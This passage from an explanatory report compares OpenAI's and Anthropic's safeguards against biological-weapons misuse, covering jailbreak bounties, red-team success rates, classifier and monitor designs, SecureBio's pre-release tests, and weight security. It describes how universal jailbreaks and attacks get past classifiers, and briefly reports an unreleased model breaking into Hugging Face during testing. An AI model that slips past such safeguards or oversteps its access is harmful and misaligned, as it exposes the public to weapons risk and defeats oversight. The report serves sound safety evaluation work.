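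OpenAI's silence about the results is weak evidence of whether anyone won. It would suggest that nobody did only if OpenAI were more likely to announce a win than a contest without a winner. But winners cannot speak without OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI has good reason not to publicize a working jailbreak, at least until it has fixed it. The silence could instead suggest that somebody won, since a company whose safeguards had survived a year of paid attacks would want people to know. This argument seems weak too, because companies leave plenty of unremarkable results unpublished. The higher prize in July 2026 doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had won, or because it wanted better entrants for a more capable model.

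Even an announcement that nobody had won would have been only modest evidence that the safeguards worked, partly because the prize was small for the effort required. By November 2026, OpenAI was offering up to $172,000 for exceptional findings in its ordinary security program (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The specialists who attacked GPT-5 needed about 127 hours for each actionable result, and OpenAI thought the monitor would have stopped even those. Someone who spent 130 hours on the original contest with a one-in-ten chance of being first could expect to earn about $19 an hour. Some skilled people would enter anyway, out of interest or concern, but others might prefer work that pays better or that they can publish, and someone planning an attack would have a different motive.

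The fixed set of questions is another limitation. Suppose a jailbreak works on 80% of dangerous questions, and its successes are independent. It would get answers to all ten questions on about 11% of tries (0.8^10), and to all five on a five-question list on about 33%. It could easily fail to win the ten-question prize, yet be very useful to someone who had months to ask questions. A shorter list makes the prize easier to win, but a win is then weaker evidence that the jailbreak is universal. Entrants might also tune a prompt to the particular questions.

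So the bounty is more useful for finding holes in the safeguards than as public evidence about them. OpenAI would learn what to fix from a single valid entry, but the public learns almost nothing whether or not anyone submits one.

Information about real use has come from news reporting. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, July 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation into such requests during the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of them concerned poisons. The investigation shows that people were asking ChatGPT dangerous questions a year before the public heard about it, but it is not evidence that anyone had a universal jailbreak.

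Independent testers, unlike bounty entrants, can publish their findings. The same month, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, had obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. The highest success rate was 88%. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, because a chatbot can reveal something about biological weapons without giving the kind of actionable help that OpenAI's specialists were looking for.

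### A missing layer in GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's December 2026 report shows how a layer of safeguards can disappear without users noticing. SecureBio received early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before the release. One of its tests asks a model to help evade the screening of DNA orders, which OpenAI classes as weaponization. With the biological classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them.

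In some cases the model steered the request toward a harmless example and kept helping. SecureBio warned that this help could still apply to a dangerous one. The model was also capable enough for its refusals to matter. A version with no safeguards scored 69.8% on the task, slightly below the 72.8% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

Throughout the assessment, the classifiers blocked every request to the versions with full production safeguards. Anyone testing only the finished product would not have discovered that the model's own refusals had almost vanished. The product was supposed to have several defenses against these requests, but for this task nearly all the protection came from the classifiers.

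The difference matters when the classifiers fail. If an attacker got one request in a hundred past them, a model that refused 2.1% of the time would help with almost all of those requests, while a model that always refused would help with none. SecureBio also pointed out that OpenAI may turn classifiers off for vetted researchers under trusted access, which makes safety depend more on the model's training.

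SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the new version refused every request on the test. Outside testing led to a fix before release, which was possible only because OpenAI let SecureBio test the model without its classifiers. But SecureBio tested the fix on the same task that had revealed the problem, using direct requests and not jailbreaks, so the perfect score may not extend to other dangerous requests. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in the year, the launch candidate refused the DNA-screening task outright, but after its limited release the model refused only 66% of a broader set of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%.

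## How does OpenAI's case compare with Anthropic's, and what did critics say?

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, although it had not determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It called for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard of deployment and security, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under the baseline standard, ASL-2.

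Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it acted early because it wanted the protections working before its policy might require them, and because it expected to need practice in refining them. It also had some evidence that Opus 4 was different from the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had been far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tests, and some outside red teamers told Anthropic that it performed unlike any model they had tested before.

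These reasons are close to the ones OpenAI later gave for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, but the two companies' policies assign the burden of proof differently. Anthropic said in its announcement that its policy requires stronger protections both for a model that reaches a threshold and for any model not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic presented ASL-3 for Opus 4 as voluntary caution, but by that wording the policy may have required it. OpenAI's framework has no such rule for doubtful cases, and its closest provision is a promise to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI described o3 as on the cusp, and Anthropic's rule would have required the stronger safeguards for such a model.

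| | OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | significant help for people with basic technical training in obtaining, making or using weapons of all four kinds |
| Reason for precaution | small gains may add up (Agent); readiness for later models (GPT-5) | could not rule out the need; wanted protections working first |
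| Main worry | universal jailbreaks used over weeks or months | the same |
| Filters | topical classifier, then reasoning monitor | Constitutional Classifiers on inputs and outputs |
| Account bans | central to the argument | not among the listed ASL-3 measures |
| Bounty at launch | $25,000 for one universal prompt, $10,000 for a set of prompts | $1,500 to $26,000, depending on quality and breadth |
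| Trusted access | planned | in place, after manual vetting |
| Grounds for relaxing safeguards | a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones | further tests show the model is below the threshold |

Constitutional Classifiers are language models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs and can block an answer in real time. To train them, Anthropic wrote rules that sort requests into prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be acceptable but relate to the threat. It then generated synthetic examples of each kind. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold is broader.

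OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in how they expect to stop a persistent attacker. OpenAI tries to detect the attacker and ban the account, while Anthropic puts more effort into detecting the jailbreak. Anthropic reviews conversations afterwards with slower, stronger classifiers, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, and then retrains its filters. Its approach depends less on keeping a banned user from opening a second account. But if nobody posts, sells or reports a jailbreak, only Anthropic's own monitoring and testing can find it.

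### Anthropic's test evidence

Anthropic made its case in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The company's largest red-teaming exercises tested earlier classifiers, beginning with the prototype described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025). For that study, 405 invited people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a guarded model. None of them found a universal jailbreak that made it answer in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

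Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that the four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

Even the successful methods did not transfer easily from one question to the next. Attackers who had already gotten the model to answer seven questions still needed at least three hours for the last one. They also had feedback from a grader, which a real attacker would lack. But Anthropic overstated how much the jailbreaks damaged the answers. It wrote that a helpful-only model's answers scored consistently much higher, but on one of the eight questions the jailbroken answers scored higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Across all eight, they scored about 70% as high as the helpful-only answers. The attackers moved on as soon as they reached a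 passing score, so they might have extracted more by continuing.

By the time Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had replaced these classifiers with smaller ones tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and it warned that the new system might be less robust. It tested the release candidate on attacks that had extracted at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give in an earlier bounty. The earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming, scored 93.1% on this set, and the new one scored 98.3%. Anthropic also disguised 25 harmful biology questions in many known ways to make about 10,000 test cases, and the new system blocked 99.7% of them.

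This is good evidence that the replacement was no weaker against known attacks, but a real attacker would adapt. OpenAI's checks on Gray Swan's attacks have the same limitation.

The classifiers also blocked 72.3% of the items in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic took this as a sign of broad coverage and did not expect 100%, because the test leaves out some clearly hazardous material. But the classifiers would probably also have blocked many legitimate questions from virologists, which makes exemptions for vetted users more important.

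Anthropic also tested how much a jailbreak helps a novice. It gave 24 people with technical training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems.

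Unlike OpenAI's novice study, this trial included a helpful-only group, so it can separate the effect of the safeguards from the limits of the model. The results suggest that the model could help a good deal and that this jailbreak removed most of the benefit. But with eight people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain from the jailbreak. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would worsen the answers as much.

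Anthropic's argument also depends on repairing its safeguards quickly. The company took about 16,000 prompts from past red teaming, trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into production could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material, with false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

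Anthropic's conclusion was more modest than OpenAI's claim that users could not cause severe harm by the routes in its threat model. The Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that people could read it more strictly. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Even so, someone who spent two months on a weapon might have a working jailbreak for as many as 6 to 12 days. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gave a number that it could later check.

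### The bounties

Before the launch, Anthropic ran a jailbreak bounty through the platform HackerOne, with its ASL-3 classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. It then turned this into a continuing program for Opus 4, open to invited researchers and others who applied. It paid more for jailbreaks that were more universal and gave better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours for a top-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. OpenAI's $25,000 would come to $500 an hour for the same amount of work. Both figures assume that the attacker succeeds. Anthropic's sliding scale probably made entering less risky, since a weaker jailbreak could still earn something.

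Anthropic reported that the bounty and its other red teaming had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that it had effective fixes for all of them. It did not say how many there were or how much it had paid, but this is still more than OpenAI has published about the results of its own bounty.

### Protecting the model weights

Filters and bans work only while the company controls the model. Anyone who stole the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without these safeguards, so ASL-3 and OpenAI's High level both include security requirements.

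Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls, many of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. The most unusual is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so slowing down copying gives the company time to notice a theft. Copying one terabyte of weights at 10 megabytes a second, for example, would take more than a day. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and did not give the rates. To get temporary access to the weights, employees must also use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security, near the bottom of the 5–10% range expected under the standard.

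The standard does not aim to stop some important potential thieves, including state hackers who target Anthropic specifically. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its coverage of insiders, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excludes all sophisticated insiders, the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic defines them as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

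Anthropic reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak. This argument is less convincing if the thief publishes the weights, since one theft could then give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic considered that outcome unlikely too, partly because it expected to learn of the leak and act to shut it down.

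OpenAI's framework lists the security practices it requires for models it treats as High, including layered defenses, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. But the ChatGPT Agent system card has only one paragraph on security, which Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch called vacuous. He thought OpenAI probably believed it met its own High security standard, but he could not tell whether it was claiming to. He also thought the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly prove such a claim false. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it had outlined additional security controls in June 2025, as its models approached the biology threshold. This suggests OpenAI was working on the problem but does not show whether it met the standard.

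Anthropic's longer description of its security gives auditors and critics specific commitments to check, though length does not prove better security and companies have good reason to keep some defenses secret. The difference between the two companies' accounts mattered a good deal to Stein-Perlman, who worried more about someone stealing a model's weights than about people misusing it through the API.

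### What the critics said

Some biosecurity specialists responded warmly to OpenAI's approach. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran, of the nonprofit NTI, praised the company for classifying the Agent as High without definitive evidence and for publishing a detailed system card. Teran also asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user. OpenAI's later red-teaming reports partly answer the jailbreak question, but the company has published much less about how quickly it catches real misuse.

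Stein-Perlman judged OpenAI's work on the Agent to be similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than all other AI companies', though he thought Anthropic was better in other ways. This seems about right for the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI published more about outside attacks on the product it was releasing, while Anthropic ran the more informative novice study and said far more about security.

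Transformer, a publication about AI, complained more broadly that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies" to avoid a serious biological risk, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic had both written their own rules and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

Anthropic had already faced a specific version of this complaint. On the day Opus 4 came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic was now releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, and Lovely argued that it had not kept the promise. The article also appeared on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site.

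Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that it had a formal process for such changes. It later added that the current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is nearing a threshold, and that these were missing. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it needed ASL-3.

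Lovely was right that Anthropic had dropped a commitment, but only partly right that it did so "quietly". In the March 2025 changelog entry for its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that it had decided to drop a commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. The summary on its website mentions the replacement commitment but not the dropped one. The change had some practical importance because version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, required a follow-up assessment to confirm that a model under ASL-3 needed nothing stricter. Such an assessment is harder for outsiders to judge if the company has not said in advance what results would count as a warning.

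Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard that May, and Lovely agreed that this was the more significant retreat. That seems right, because the change affected which thieves Anthropic had to defend against, and it came just before the standard first applied to a model.

### If other companies have weaker safeguards

Someone who cannot get dangerous help from ChatGPT or Claude may try another model. If that model is equally capable and easier to jailbreak, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards would mainly stop people who do not look elsewhere. The safeguards achieve more when ChatGPT and Claude are more capable than their rivals, because they keep the extra capability from misusers until other models catch up. Rivals and regulators can also learn from them what is practical.

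Both companies measure uplift against a fixed point in the past, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic. A model can therefore still count as dangerous even if rival models offer the same help. But OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to conclude that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions should slow a race to the bottom, but standards could still fall step by step if each company only had to be slightly more protective than the least protective one.

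Anthropic gave more weight to the same problem when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It now argued that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, the world might be less safe. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

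### What the frameworks require in late 2026

Biology is one of the areas where Anthropic kept a firm commitment of its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research organization that studies AI governance, lists ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons among the measures Anthropic promises regardless of its competitors. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds in this area:

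- For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers.
- For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, it will apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It will also identify the most worrying paths to harm and advise policymakers on detecting them early.

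For the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that AI companies make their models hard to jailbreak or steal, even for well-funded teams, but it does not promise to achieve this alone. Anthropic must publish a risk report on its models every three to six months.

OpenAI's requirements for biology are still those of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. A model rated High needs security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before external release. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. Companies therefore no longer operate on goodwill alone, as Transformer complained they did in 2025. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

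In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the underlying framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The change came about because OpenAI had found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and because an unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework.

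The rewrite could matter for biology too. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the text does not specify any. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had to work these out when a model reached the threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and would be released with stronger safeguards. OpenAI could face the same problem if a model reaches Critical in biology.
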